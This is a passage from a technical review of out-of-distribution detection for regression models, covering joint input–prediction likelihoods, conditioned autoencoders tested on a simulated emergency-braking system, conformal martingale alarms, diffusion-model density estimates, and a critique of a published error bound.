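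d²(x, y) = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²) = x² + (y − ρx)²/(1 − ρ²).

The joint density falls as d² rises, so ranking pairs by d² is equivalent to ranking them by joint likelihood. The term x² is the input-only score. The other term, the disagreement, measures how far the output is from the ideal prediction, relative to the usual variation of y. d² exceeds 5.99 for 5% of training pairs, and x² exceeds 3.84 for 5%. At x = 1.5, the input-only score is 2.25, below its threshold of 3.84 whatever the output.

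| Output paired with x = 1.5 | x² | Disagreement | d² | Above 5.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output of −1.5 | 2.25 | 87.75 | 90.00 | Yes |
| Ideal prediction of 1.425 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | No |
| Faulty prediction of 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.78 | 11.03 | Yes |

A true output of −1.5 would be almost impossible under the training distribution, but ordinary if the correlation had changed to −0.95. After that change, x and y are each still standard normal, so neither p(x) nor p(y) has changed. The model still returns 0.95x, and its root-mean-square error rises from 0.31 to 1.93, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

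A detector with access to the true outputs could raise an alarm whenever x and y have opposite signs, which happens for about 10% of pairs before the change and 90% after it. The running model has only its own prediction of 1.425, which gives a d² of 2.25 both before and after the change.

The ideal prediction adds nothing to the score, because its disagreement is always zero and d² equals x² for every input. Engineers derived the threshold of 5.99 from pairs with true outputs, which vary more than the predictions, so with an ideal model only 1.4% of ordinary inputs exceed it. The joint detector therefore misses more shifted inputs. If the mean of x rises by 3, it catches 71% of them, compared with 85% for the input-only detector. Engineers can avoid this loss by setting the threshold on held-back inputs paired with their predictions, which lowers it to 3.84 and makes the two detectors identical.

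ŷ helps only for the faulty prediction. That prediction, 0.5, is 0.925 below the ideal prediction of 1.425, or about three standard deviations of y around the ideal. At this x, the joint detector raises an alarm for any prediction more than 0.60 from 1.425. It doesn't need the true output to do this, and the input alone gives no reason for an alarm.

### The density model as a second predictor

The split into an input term and an output term works for any joint distribution. Raonić and colleagues write it as

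log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ|x).

A diffusion model, fitted to the training pairs without using the regression model, estimates the joint likelihood of an input x and the regression model's prediction ŷ. The log of this likelihood is the sum of log p(x), which is an ordinary input-only score, and log p(ŷ|x), which depends on what the diffusion model has learned about the outputs that go with x. The diffusion model is in effect a second, separately trained predictor, and the score falls when it assigns a low likelihood to the regression model's prediction.

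Suppose the density model's distribution of outputs for a given x is normal, with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). Then

log p(ŷ|x) = −(ŷ − m(x))²/(2s(x)²) − log s(x) − ½ log 2π.

This can be low because ŷ is far from m(x), or because s(x) is large and the density is spread over many outputs. In the correlated example, s(x) was the same everywhere, so only the distance between ŷ and m(x) mattered.

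Raonić and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem where the width matters. The true function is a slow sine wave for negative x and one 50 times faster for positive x. They trained a small network on 5,000 points spread evenly over both halves. The network fitted the slow half well, but its predictions in the fast half collapsed towards the average. The diffusion model did not follow the fast oscillation either, and spread its probability across the whole range of outputs from −1 to 1.

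The joint likelihood is still informative, even though both models failed on the same part of the function. A density spread evenly from −1 to 1 equals 0.5 throughout that range, while a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.02 peaks at about 20. Predictions in the fast half therefore receive lower likelihoods, even if they match the density model's average. Since p(x) is the same in both halves, an input-only density score could not distinguish the halves.

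The input term has its own use. In another set of toy problems, the same researchers gave the network a tenth as many training points for negative x as for positive x, and its errors were 3 to 10 times larger for negative x. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows what a detector can miss without this term. Its example uses normal variables with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. The detector scores each pair of input and true output by p(y|x) alone, converts the scores to conformal p-values, and tracks a statistic that grows when the p-values stop being uniform.

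After 10,000 ordinary pairs, the means of x and y moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the statistic rose above 10²⁵⁵. When the means moved to (20, 10) instead, the statistic did not grow. The point (20, 10) lies on the line y = 0.5x, which gives the ideal prediction, so p(y|x) had not changed. The missed shift was much larger than the detected one, with a squared Mahalanobis distance between the old and new means of 400, compared with 5.3.

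Missing the shift did no harm in that example because the predictor used the true line and its prediction intervals stayed valid and equally narrow. A network trained on inputs between −3 and 3 has no data to constrain its prediction at x = 20. The density model's estimate of p(y|x) is equally untested there, which is a good reason to keep log p(x) in the score.

Adding the two terms can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the input again has 100 independent coordinates, and y has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. The faulty prediction contributes 8.78, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for that term alone. But it is easy to miss in the total, because the input's squared length has a standard deviation of about 14. This dilution problem is worst when the input has many coordinates and the output is a single number, as in the distance network. Checking the two terms separately would help,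 although engineers would need a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

The second predictor is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the regression model. If both models' errors have standard deviation s and correlation r, the gap between their predictions has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). This is 1.41s when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.45s when r is 0.9, and zero when the errors are identical.

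There is some reason to expect the two models to make independent errors on shifted data. *When to Trust a PFN* cites earlier work that observed that separately trained models often agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. The gap between their predictions also exposes a corrupted or badly trained regression model if the density model is sound, but it does not show which model is wrong. If the density model were reliably more accurate, engineers could use its predictions instead, provided they had enough computing power.

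But both models learn from the same training pairs, so they can easily make the same mistake. If the training distances contain a systematic measurement error, both models learn it. Similarly, if both models estimate distance from apparent size, both will place the double-sized car at about 10 m when it is 20 m away, and p(ŷ|x) will be high despite the error. The joint likelihood can then fall only through log p(x), if the car looks unusual in some other way.

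An experiment by Raonić and colleagues also shows that a model with a higher joint likelihood is not always more accurate. They paired the same density model with several regression networks trained to predict how waves spread. For each network, predictions with low likelihoods tended to have large errors. But C-FNO received higher likelihoods than two other networks while making larger errors, so the researchers advise against using likelihood to choose between regression models.

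## Autoencoders conditioned on the predicted value

A detector can take the output into account by using an autoencoder trained together with the regression model, so that the autoencoder organises images by the value they represent. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built such a detector for the simulated emergency braking system between 2020 and 2022. In their braking tests, it did not significantly outperform input-only detectors. A later test on handwritten digits showed a large gain, but the task was classification rather than regression.

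### The variational autoencoder for regression

An ordinary autoencoder maps each image x to a single short code z, whereas the encoder q(z|x) of a *variational* autoencoder returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution over codes. The model draws a code z from this distribution, and the decoder p(x|z) turns z into a reconstruction x̂. Training also moves q(z|x) towards a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard normal.

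Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019), in *Variational AutoEncoder For Regression*, adapted this model to estimate a person's age from a brain scan. They write c for the quantity to be predicted, and they add two parts. The *regressor* q(c|x) is a regression network that returns a prediction and a standard deviation. The *latent generator* p(z|c) replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on c:

p(z|c) = N(uc, σ²I).

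This is a normal distribution with variance σ² in every direction, centred on c times u, a vector of length one learned in training. In the braking example, suppose z has two numbers and u = (1, 0). The codes for a car 20 m away then centre on (20, 0), and those for a car 30 m away centre on (30, 0). The second number can encode information unrelated to distance, such as the weather.

Training maximises a lower bound on log p(x):

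L(x) = −KL(q(c|x)‖p(c)) + E[log p(x|z)] − E[KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|c))].

KL is the same non-negative measure of mismatch as before. The first average is over codes drawn from the encoder, and the second is over values of c drawn from the regressor.

The first term keeps the regressor's predictions close to a prior distribution of ages, p(c). Zhao and colleagues knew the true age of every training subject, so they replaced this term with log q(c|x) evaluated at the true age. The new term trains the regressor to predict age accurately, as in ordinary regression.

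The second term rewards good reconstructions. For their decoder, log p(x|z) equals −½‖x − x̂‖² plus a constant.

The third term connects the two tasks. If the encoder's distribution has mean μ(x) and the same variance σ² as the generator's, then

KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|c)) = ‖μ(x) − uc‖²/(2σ²).

The penalty is therefore the squared distance between the encoder's code for the image and the centre of the codes for the predicted value. Training can reduce it by changing the code, the prediction or the direction u.

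Zhao and colleagues tested the model on scans of 245 healthy people aged 18 to 86. It explained 67% of the variance in age from 299 measurements of brain regions, compared with 56% for the same regressor trained without the autoencoder. The figures were 81% and 79% from three-dimensional images. Joint training made the predictions somewhat more accurate, but this experiment did not test detection.

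### Its first use, against adversarial images

The Vanderbilt group's first detector for the braking system, described in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a plain variational autoencoder and took only images as input. The researchers also tested it on a self-driving controller that an attacker misleads by painting lines on the road. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked drives, although only 69 of them ended in a crash. The researchers did not resolve how to tell harmful attacks from harmless ones using images alone.

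Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) then switched to the model of Zhao and colleagues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*. They expected the output to help detect adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong prediction, because a small change to the image causes a large change in the output.

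The attack changed the pixels slightly, in the direction that brought the predicted distance closest to 100 m. In one simulated drive the error reached almost 20 m, and the car hit the stopped vehicle ahead. The detector caught all 100 attacks, with an average delay of 1 to 9 frames depending on its settings, and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives.

Cai and colleagues attribute the result to how the model arranges its codes. The attacked image shows a nearby car, but its code falls in the region for large distances. The decoder therefore produces an image of a distant car, which differs greatly from the attacked one. They did not compare the detector with an input-only one, and they left whether the output helps to future work.

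The prediction affects this score less directly than the explanation suggests. The detector draws its codes from q(z|x), which depends only on the image. The prediction shapes the encoder during training, through the third term of L(x), but the decoder does not receive ŷ when the car is running. If a software fault changed the prediction after the network computed it, the reconstruction error would stay the same.

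The attack probably affected the codes because the encoder and the regressor shared their first layers, so disturbing one could also disturb the other. The 2022 version of the method trains the predictor first, then freezes it while training the encoder, decoder and latent generator. An attack on a separately trained predictor might not change the codes as much.

This detector therefore falls between the two kinds. Its basic score depends only on x, as an input-only detector's does, but the researchers used the training outputs to build it. Unlike the joint likelihood, it does not check whether ŷ is plausible for a given x.

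### From reconstruction error to an alarm

The detector's basic score is the squared reconstruction error,

α = ‖x − x̂‖².

A reconstruction error means little by itself. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns against treating it as a calibrated probability of abnormality. To give the errors a scale, the Vanderbilt group compares each one with the errors on held-out calibration images. This method, *inductive conformal anomaly detection*, uses p-values like the conformal ones described earlier. It cannot help the detector flag an unfamiliar image that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

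For each new image, the detector draws N codes and decodes them into N reconstructions. Each reconstruction has its own error and its own p-value, the share of calibration errors that are at least as large. The detector then combines the N p-values into

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.

For a fixed ε, the factor εp^(ε−1) averages 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1, but is large when p is small. With ε = 0.5, for example, it is 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.56 for p = 0.81. Multiplying the factors accumulates evidence that the p-values are too small, and integrating over ε avoids choosing a single value for it. M is called a *martingale* because its expected value stays at 1 as more independent, uniform p-values arrive.

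The last step accumulates evidence over time. M can be enormous, so the braking experiments use its logarithm in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ drains the sum while the images are ordinary, so that one strange frame has less influence than a run of them. One of the settings in the braking tests was N = 10, δ = 4 and τ = 40. If all ten p-values are equal and the logarithm is natural, the arithmetic is as follows:

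| Each p-value | log M | Contribution to the sum per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −5.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | +15.0 |

Images with p-values of 0.1 never trigger an alarm, however long they last. Three frames with p-values of 0.01 trigger one, which takes 0.15 seconds at 20 frames per second. If a reconstruction error exceeds every calibration error, the p-value is 0 and M is infinite, so the code has to replace the 0 with a small positive number. Computing the p-value as (k + 1)/(n + 1) avoids this.

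All N reconstructions come from the same image, so the N p-values of an ordinary image are not independent and uniform, although the early papers treated them that way to justify M. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) corrected the claim in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, noting that the codes depend on the input and so do not follow the calibration distribution.

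If ten p-values were independent and uniform, M would reach the value in the table's last row, about 180 million, at most once in 180 million images. But an ordinary image that is harder to reconstruct than 99% of the calibration images can have all ten p-values near 0.01. If the reconstructions are nearly identical, this happens for about one ordinary image in a hundred.

Successive frames of a drive also resemble each other, so an unusual but harmless object can keep S rising. In one ordinary drive, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly lowered the p-values until the car had passed it. The theory therefore does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate for the complete detector, so engineers have to measure the rate on test drives and adjust δ and τ accordingly.

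### Weighting pixels by their relevance

α weights the reconstruction error of every pixel equally, including the pixels of the speed-limit sign, which hardly matter for estimating the distance to the car ahead. In 2021 Cai and colleagues addressed this with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a technique for explaining a network's prediction. LRP starts from the prediction ŷ and works backwards through the regressor, dividing ŷ among the neurons of each layer according to their contributions, until every pixel has a share.

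For example, if a single linear layer computes ŷ = 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = 4, then ŷ = 10. The relevance of each input is its contribution to ŷ, which is 6 for a and 4 for b, or 0.6 and 0.4 as shares of the total.

The new score multiplies the squared error at each pixel by that pixel's relevance r and averages the result:

α = mean of r(x − x̂)².

The relevance map gives the output a second, more direct way to affect the score. The map depends on the regression model and its prediction for this image, so changing the model changes the score even if the reconstruction stays the same. The weighting also counteracts dilution. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates and f(x) = x₁, all the relevance falls on x₁, so reconstruction errors in the other 99 coordinates no longer obscure a change in x₁.

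The drawback is that the detector becomes less sensitive to anything the regressor barely uses. If a trailer has an unfamiliar shape and the regressor assigns it little relevance, a large reconstruction error on the trailer hardly raises the score, even though the prediction may be wrong because the regressor made so little use of the trailer.

In the first version, the p-values also fell during ordinary drives as the car approached the vehicle ahead, because that vehicle filled more of the image and more pixels became relevant. The 2022 paper divides the relevance map by its sum because total contributions differ between images.

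An earlier experiment by Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, supports using the regression model in this way. Their network predicted a steering angle from a road image. A related technique, VisualBackProp, produced a map of the pixels that contributed most to the prediction, and they trained a plain autoencoder on these maps instead of the images. The maps picked out the edge of the road after the steering network was trained on real angles but not after it was trained on random ones, so they contained information from the outputs.

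Chen and colleagues trained on real road images and tested 500 of them against 500 images from a model car on an indoor track. Squared error separated the two groups better when computed on the maps than on the original images. Replacing squared error with a measure of structural similarity improved the separation further, and the detector then flagged all 500 indoor images. This compares the method with an input-only baseline on a regression task, but the test is easy because an indoor track looks so unlike a public road. Squared error on the maps failed to separate road images from copies with added noise.

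Relevance weighting can be used without the autoencoder of Zhao and colleagues. Cai and Koutsoukos later added relevance maps to their own plain autoencoder, and this reduced the effect of the speed-limit sign. A gain from relevance weighting is therefore evidence that using the regression model helps, but not that conditioning the codes on its prediction helps.

### The emergency-braking tests

The main regression experiment took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Cai and colleagues trained the model on 15,920 images and used another 3,980 for calibration. The distances were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50 m, and the simulator's rain setting, which runs from 0 to 100, stayed between 0 and 20. They then tested three shifts, with 50 shifted drives for each:

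- For covariate shift, they raised the rain setting to between 30 and 100.
- For target shift, they removed all distances between 15 and 45 m from the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on drives covering 0 to 50 m.
- For label concept shift, they doubled the size of the vehicle ahead.

The table shows how many of 50 drives had a false alarm or a missed shift. Each cell gives results for 5, 10 and 20 reconstructions per image, in that order, with δ and τ adjusted for each.

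| Shift | Outcome | Without relevance weighting | With relevance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain | False alarms | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Heavier rain | Misses | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Unseen distances | False alarms | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unseen distances | Misses | 13, 11, 14 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Double-sized vehicle | False alarms | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Double-sized vehicle | Misses | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

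Both versions detected every drive with heavier rain or a double-sized vehicle. Relevance weighting detected the larger vehicle earlier, but it caused false alarms in 6% to 8% of ordinary drives. With only 50 drives, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The difference is clearest for unseen distances, where relevance weighting cut the misses from between 11 and 14 drives out of 50 to 2 or 3. However, the two versions were compared at the same thresholds, not the same false-alarm rate, and the weighted one raised 3 or 4 more false alarms on ordinary drives in the other two tests. The improvement is probably real, since the 9 to 12 extra detections outnumber those extra false alarms. Its size is uncertain because the researchers retrained the model for the unseen-distance test and did not report its false alarms.

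Drawing more reconstructions took longer and did not consistently reduce the misses. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the median time per image without relevance weighting rose from 12 ms for 5 reconstructions to 43 ms for 20. Relevance weighting added about 5 ms. Most settings stayed well under the system's limit of 50 ms per image, but with 20 reconstructions and relevance weighting, the median was 48 ms and the slowest case took 54.8 ms.

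### Why using the output made no clear difference

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their results "do not show any significant improvements" over methods that use only the input, and they proposed designing another experiment to demonstrate the benefit. This is the braking work's most important finding for anyone choosing a detector for a regression model, because it comes from the people who developed the method.

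The 2021 tables contain no input-only detector, so they do not show how one would have compared. The best available reference is the group's earlier detector for the same braking task, which used a plain variational autoencoder. It missed none of 92 drives with heavier rain and raised at most 2 false alarms in 108 ordinary drives. The set-up was different, with cars starting about 100 m apart and rain that increased during the drive. Still, that detector already caught every shifted drive, so modelling the output as well could not have improved its detection rate.

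A likely reason is that all three tests changed the images, as noted earlier for the missing distances between 15 and 45 m. Heavy rain is visible across the whole image, and no training image shows a vehicle twice the usual size. An input-only autoencoder could detect any of these changes.

An unchanged model's predictions shift only when its inputs do, so an experiment showing the benefit of using the output would need a shift in the images that is hard to detect with a general input score. One candidate is a small change to the part of the image from which the network estimates distance, while the road, sky and buildings vary as usual. The experiment would also need a plain autoencoder with the same architecture and false-alarm rate as the conditioned one. Testing both autoencoders with and without relevance weighting would separate the effect of the conditioned codes from that of the relevance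 map.

### The 2022 ablation on handwritten digits

In 2022, Cai and colleagues compared the conditioned autoencoder with a plain one, but on a classification task, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The predictor returned a digit class instead of a continuous value, and the latent generator gave each class its own region of codes. They trained on six randomly chosen digits and treated the other four as OOD, a setup they describe as label shift.

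| Score | AUROC, one sample | AUROC, several samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Conditioned autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Conditioned autoencoder with automatic balancing, reconstruction error | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| Conditioned autoencoder, distance to the class centre | 0.874 | 0.870 |
| Conditioned autoencoder with automatic balancing, distance to the class centre | 0.803 | 0.805 |

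Conditioning raised the AUROC for reconstruction error by about 0.15, whereas drawing several samples added less than 0.03. With automatic balancing, the training procedure sets the weight between good reconstruction and well-organised codes. The researchers did not report results for the plain autoencoder with automatic balancing, but balancing added at most 0.027 to the conditioned autoencoder's reconstruction score, so its absence is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two autoencoders.

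Under covariate shift, both kinds of autoencoder reached an AUROC of 1.000, whether the test images were digits on coloured backgrounds or photographs of house numbers. As in heavy rain, the images had changed so much that the plain autoencoder was sufficient.

Cai and colleagues attribute the gain on unknown digits to the use of the output. This may work because conditioning gathers the codes into six separate groups. If a 4 is unknown and the network treats it like a 9, its code lies near those of the 9s, so the decoder draws something like a 9 and reconstructs the 4 poorly. A plain autoencoder has no such groups and may assemble a passable 4 from strokes it learned from other digits.

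This may not carry over to regression, where the codes vary continuously with the predicted value. A car 30 m away lies between the training distances of 15 and 45 m, so the decoder may reconstruct it well by interpolating. The reconstruction error would be low even though that distance was not in the training data. This could be one reason the unweighted detector missed about a quarter of the drives with unseen distances.

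The class-centre score measures how far a code lies from the average code of its predicted class. It has no direct equivalent in regression either, and Cai and colleagues rule it out there because the output is continuous. But the latent generator gives a centre for any predicted value, such as uŷ in the original model, so the distance from the code to that centre would be a natural substitute. Unlike reconstruction error, this distance would compare the image directly with the prediction.

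Not every classification test in the 2022 paper went as well as the one on digits. In a gearbox experiment, the researchers trained on vibration data recorded under a low load and tested on data recorded under a high one, with the same types of damage. Under this label concept shift, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. The reconstruction score, which is the one available to regression models, was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.581 with several samples. The class-centre score reached 0.698. The experiment did not include a plain autoencoder for comparison.

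Other designs feed the output directly to the decoder. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes C2AE, a 2019 method for recognising unknown classes, which is also a classification method. Its decoder receives a label vector as well as the encoded image, and a label that does not match the image can by itself make the reconstruction fail. Cai's doctoral dissertation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), adds a detector based on an adversarial autoencoder, again for classification.

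No later study seems to have repeated the ablation on a regression task. A new ablation should also include stronger input-only detectors than a plain variational autoencoder. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites comparative work in which self-supervised learning and likelihood regret detected covariate shift better. Likelihood regret measures how much an image's likelihood rises when the encoder is refitted to that image alone.

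## Joint likelihood of input and prediction from a diffusion model

The joint likelihood depends directly on the prediction, unlike the conditioned autoencoder's reconstruction error. Raonić and colleagues estimate this likelihood with a diffusion model trained on the training pairs, and flag a sample if its likelihood is too low. They also derive a bound that links the likelihood to the prediction error, but the derivation has serious gaps, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

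### Earlier hybrid models

A *hybrid model* combines a density model p(x) with a predictive model p(y|x), and the two usually share parameters. In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built one from a normalizing flow. The flow turns the input into a vector of features, and a linear model predicts y from them. One pass through the network gives both p(x) and p(y|x), and their product is the joint density. The review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) notes that this takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

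The input usually contains many more numbers than the output, so log p(x) can dominate the training objective. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore multiplied log p(x) by an adjustable constant, which improved the model's performance. The same imbalance dilutes the output term when a detector adds the two terms, and Raonić and colleagues' score has no such constant.

Because y is unknown at run time, Nalisnick and colleagues integrate the hybrid model's joint density over all possible values of y and use the resulting density, p(x), for detection. They reject an input if its density is below the lowest density of any training input, minus some slack. Like the basic conditioned autoencoder, this detector uses outputs only in training.

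One of their tests was a regression task, predicting flight delays from eight attributes. They trained on 5 million flights and tested on the next 100,000, which follow a slightly different distribution. The test flights tended to have lower values of log p(x), but the researchers did not report a detection rate. The model's root-mean-square error was worse than that of the best earlier method (40.46 against 38.38), but its average negative log-likelihood for the true delays was better (5.07 against 6.91). The researchers attribute the better likelihood to the model's ability to detect the shift, but the two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm that.

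Scoring the hybrid model's own prediction with p(y|x) would add little. If p(y|x) is normal, the prediction is its mean, so the output term depends only on the standard deviation. Raonić and colleagues use a separate diffusion model, which can assign a low likelihood to the regression model's prediction but requires a second large network. In their humidity-forecasting experiment, the diffusion model has 69 million parameters and the regression model has 42 million.

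### How a diffusion model gives a density

In the humidity experiment, x is a 128 × 128 map of humidity over South America and y is the map 12 hours later. Let w = (x, y) be the pair, treated as one list of 32,768 numbers.

The core of the diffusion model is a denoising network D, as in a reconstruction detector, but here it restores noisy pairs w + σn, where n is standard normal noise and σ is the noise level. Training minimises

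E‖D(w + σn; σ) − w‖²

at noise levels from very low to very high. The regression model plays no part in this, so engineers can replace it without retraining the diffusion model.

Let p_σ be the density of pairs with noise level σ. Its *score function* is the gradient

s(w; σ) = ∇ log p_σ(w),

which has nothing to do with a detector's score. It contains one slope for each number in w, and each slope gives the rate at which the log density changes as that number increases. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) describes it as a field of arrows pointing towards higher density.

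The denoiser provides these arrows. For an ideal denoiser,

s(w; σ) = (D(w; σ) − w)/σ²,

a result known as Tweedie's formula, which *Simulating images of radio galaxies with diffusion models* (2024) states in this form. D(w; σ) is the average of the clean pairs that could have produced the noisy pair w, so the step from w to D(w; σ) leads towards the training data. Dividing this step by σ² gives the score function.

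At run time the regression model computes ŷ, and the detector starts from w₀ = (x, ŷ). It then moves this point as the noise level rises from 0 to a large value σ_max, following the *probability-flow equation*

dw/dσ = −σ s(w; σ).

The points move without added random noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the starting points follow the data distribution, the moved points follow p_σ at every noise level. At σ_max the noise is much larger than the data, so the distribution is close to a normal distribution with a known density.

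The points spread out as they move, which lowers the density around them. To recover the density at the start, the detector has to correct for this spreading:

log p(w₀) = log p_max(w_max) − ∫ σ ∇·s(w; σ) dσ,

where w_max is the end point, p_max is the density there, and the integral runs from 0 to σ_max. The *divergence* ∇·s adds up, over all the numbers in w, how fast each slope changes as its own number changes. The integral has the same role as the log-determinant in a normalizing flow.

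The calculation is exact for one-dimensional standard normal data. The noisy data have variance 1 + σ², so s(w; σ) = −w/(1 + σ²), and the flow moves a starting point w₀ to w₀√(1 + σ²). With σ_max = 10, a point that starts at 1 ends at √101, or about 10.05, where the log density is −3.73. Adding the correction for spreading, ½ log 101 or 2.31, gives −1.42, the log density of a standard normal distribution at 1.

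Computing the divergence exactly is slow for large fields, because it needs a separate derivative for each of the 32,768 numbers. Song and colleagues use the Skilling–Hutchinson estimate instead. If J is the matrix of all the derivatives of s, the divergence is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a random vector v whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀJv equals this sum. For example, if J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), its diagonal sums to 5. The value of vᵀJv is 9 for v = (1, 1) and 1 for v = (1, −1), which average to 5. Each random vector takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the network.

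### Accuracy of the estimate

The result is the density under the diffusion model's learned distribution, which may differ from the true distribution (*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, 2026). A low training loss does not guarantee that the two are close. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) explains that when the learned score function is imperfect, the usual training loss does not bound the mismatch between the data distribution and the distribution defined by the probability-flow equation.

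Training length also matters. In Raonić and colleagues' wave-equation experiment, the median log-likelihood of the training data stayed near zero for the first 150 passes through the data, rose over the next 250, and then levelled off. The relation between likelihood and error became clear only late in training. Engineers can check for this plateau without shifted data.

The numerical solution is another source of error. Song and colleagues used a solver that adjusts its step size to meet a strict error tolerance. Raonić and colleagues used such a solver only for their one-dimensional problems. For the larger ones, they covered the whole range of noise levels in a single step with four substeps. The result may be far from the density that the diffusion model defines. However, any error common to all pairs doesn't affect detection, because the detector only compares likelihoods with a threshold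 computed in the same way.

### Threshold and running time

To set the threshold, Raonić and colleagues take a few inputs from the training distribution, 32 in most experiments, and compute the joint log-likelihood of each input with its prediction. The threshold is

median − 1.5 × standard deviation.

The detector flags a new input-prediction pair if its log-likelihood is below the threshold. This rule needs neither shifted data nor true outputs. Setting the threshold with predictions also avoids the loss of power that comes from using true outputs.

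If the log-likelihoods of ordinary pairs were normally distributed, the rule would have a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. But 32 samples give only rough estimates of the median and standard deviation. Under the same assumption, the threshold would have a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so false-alarm rates between 4% and 11% would be common. Raonić and colleagues found that the rule labelled many test inputs OOD when it used four samples, and that 128 samples gave a stable threshold.

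Raonić and colleagues take their threshold samples from the training set, which could raise the false-alarm rate further. Both networks were trained on these pairs, so the likelihoods of these pairs may be higher than those of new ordinary pairs. Held-back inputs would avoid this. Conformal calibration, which they mention as an option, would control the false-alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution, but with 32 held-back inputs the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/33, or about 3%.

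On one RTX 4090 graphics card, computing a likelihood took 0.211 seconds with 32 random vectors, 0.062 seconds with 8 and 0.020 seconds with 2, and detection was about equally good with all three. A diffusion model of similar speed would meet the braking system's limit of 0.05 seconds per image only with the smallest number of vectors. For a 12-hour weather forecast, all three times are negligible.

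### Deriving a bound on the error

Raonić and colleagues motivate the score with an inequality between the error and the joint likelihood. Let ℓ = |y − ŷ| be the error, and suppose that its average over the training distribution is ε, a number much smaller than 1. Choose any α between 0 and 1. A non-negative quantity cannot often be far above its average, so the probability that ℓ exceeds ε^α is at most

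ε/ε^α = ε^(1−α).

With ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.5, for example, the error is at most 0.01 for at least 99% of pairs.

The likelihood enters in the second step, which assumes that p(x, y) is never greater than 1. Multiplying the error by p(x, y) then cannot increase it, so ℓ p(x, y) ≤ ε^α for the same 99% of pairs. If p(x, y) is not zero, dividing by it and taking logarithms gives

log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y).

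The third step replaces the unknown y with ŷ. It assumes that log p(x, y) changes by at most L for each unit of change in y. Since ŷ is within ε^α of y for these pairs, the replacement adds at most Lε^α:

log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x, ŷ) + Lε^α.

If the last term is small, a higher joint likelihood means a lower limit on the error.

### Problems with the bound

The main problem is that the likelihood contributes nothing to the bound. The first step already limits the error to ε^α, and dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot tighten that limit. If p(x, y) = 0.1, the limit in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Any positive quantity no greater than 1 could replace p(x, y) in the derivation. If it were replaced by an image's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the same steps would appear to show that brighter images have a lower limit on their errors.

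A density can also exceed 1, because it is a probability per unit of length, area or volume. A distance spread evenly between 0 and 50 m has a density of 0.02 per metre, or 20 per kilometre. If the density has a maximum M, the second step still works if we add log M to the right-hand side, but the result is again looser than the first step. M also depends on the units, which is an example of the problem Le Lan and Dinh raised for density scores in general.

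The likelihoods in the experiments do exceed 1. For one wave that the detector correctly accepted, Raonić and colleagues report a joint log-likelihood of 19.78 and an average error of 0.097. If the last term of the bound were negligible, the error would have to be below e^(−19.78), or about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

A simpler argument does connect probability with error. If a region contains a share P of the training distribution, the average error in that region cannot exceed ε/P, because larger errors would push the overall average above ε. For the distance network, whose average error is 0.06 m, the average error is at most 0.12 m in a region containing half of the ordinary images, but could be as high as 60 m in a region containing 0.1% of them. This bound supports trusting predictions in regions that contain much of the training distribution, but it holds for any choice of regions, so it gives no reason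 to prefer the joint likelihood to the input density.

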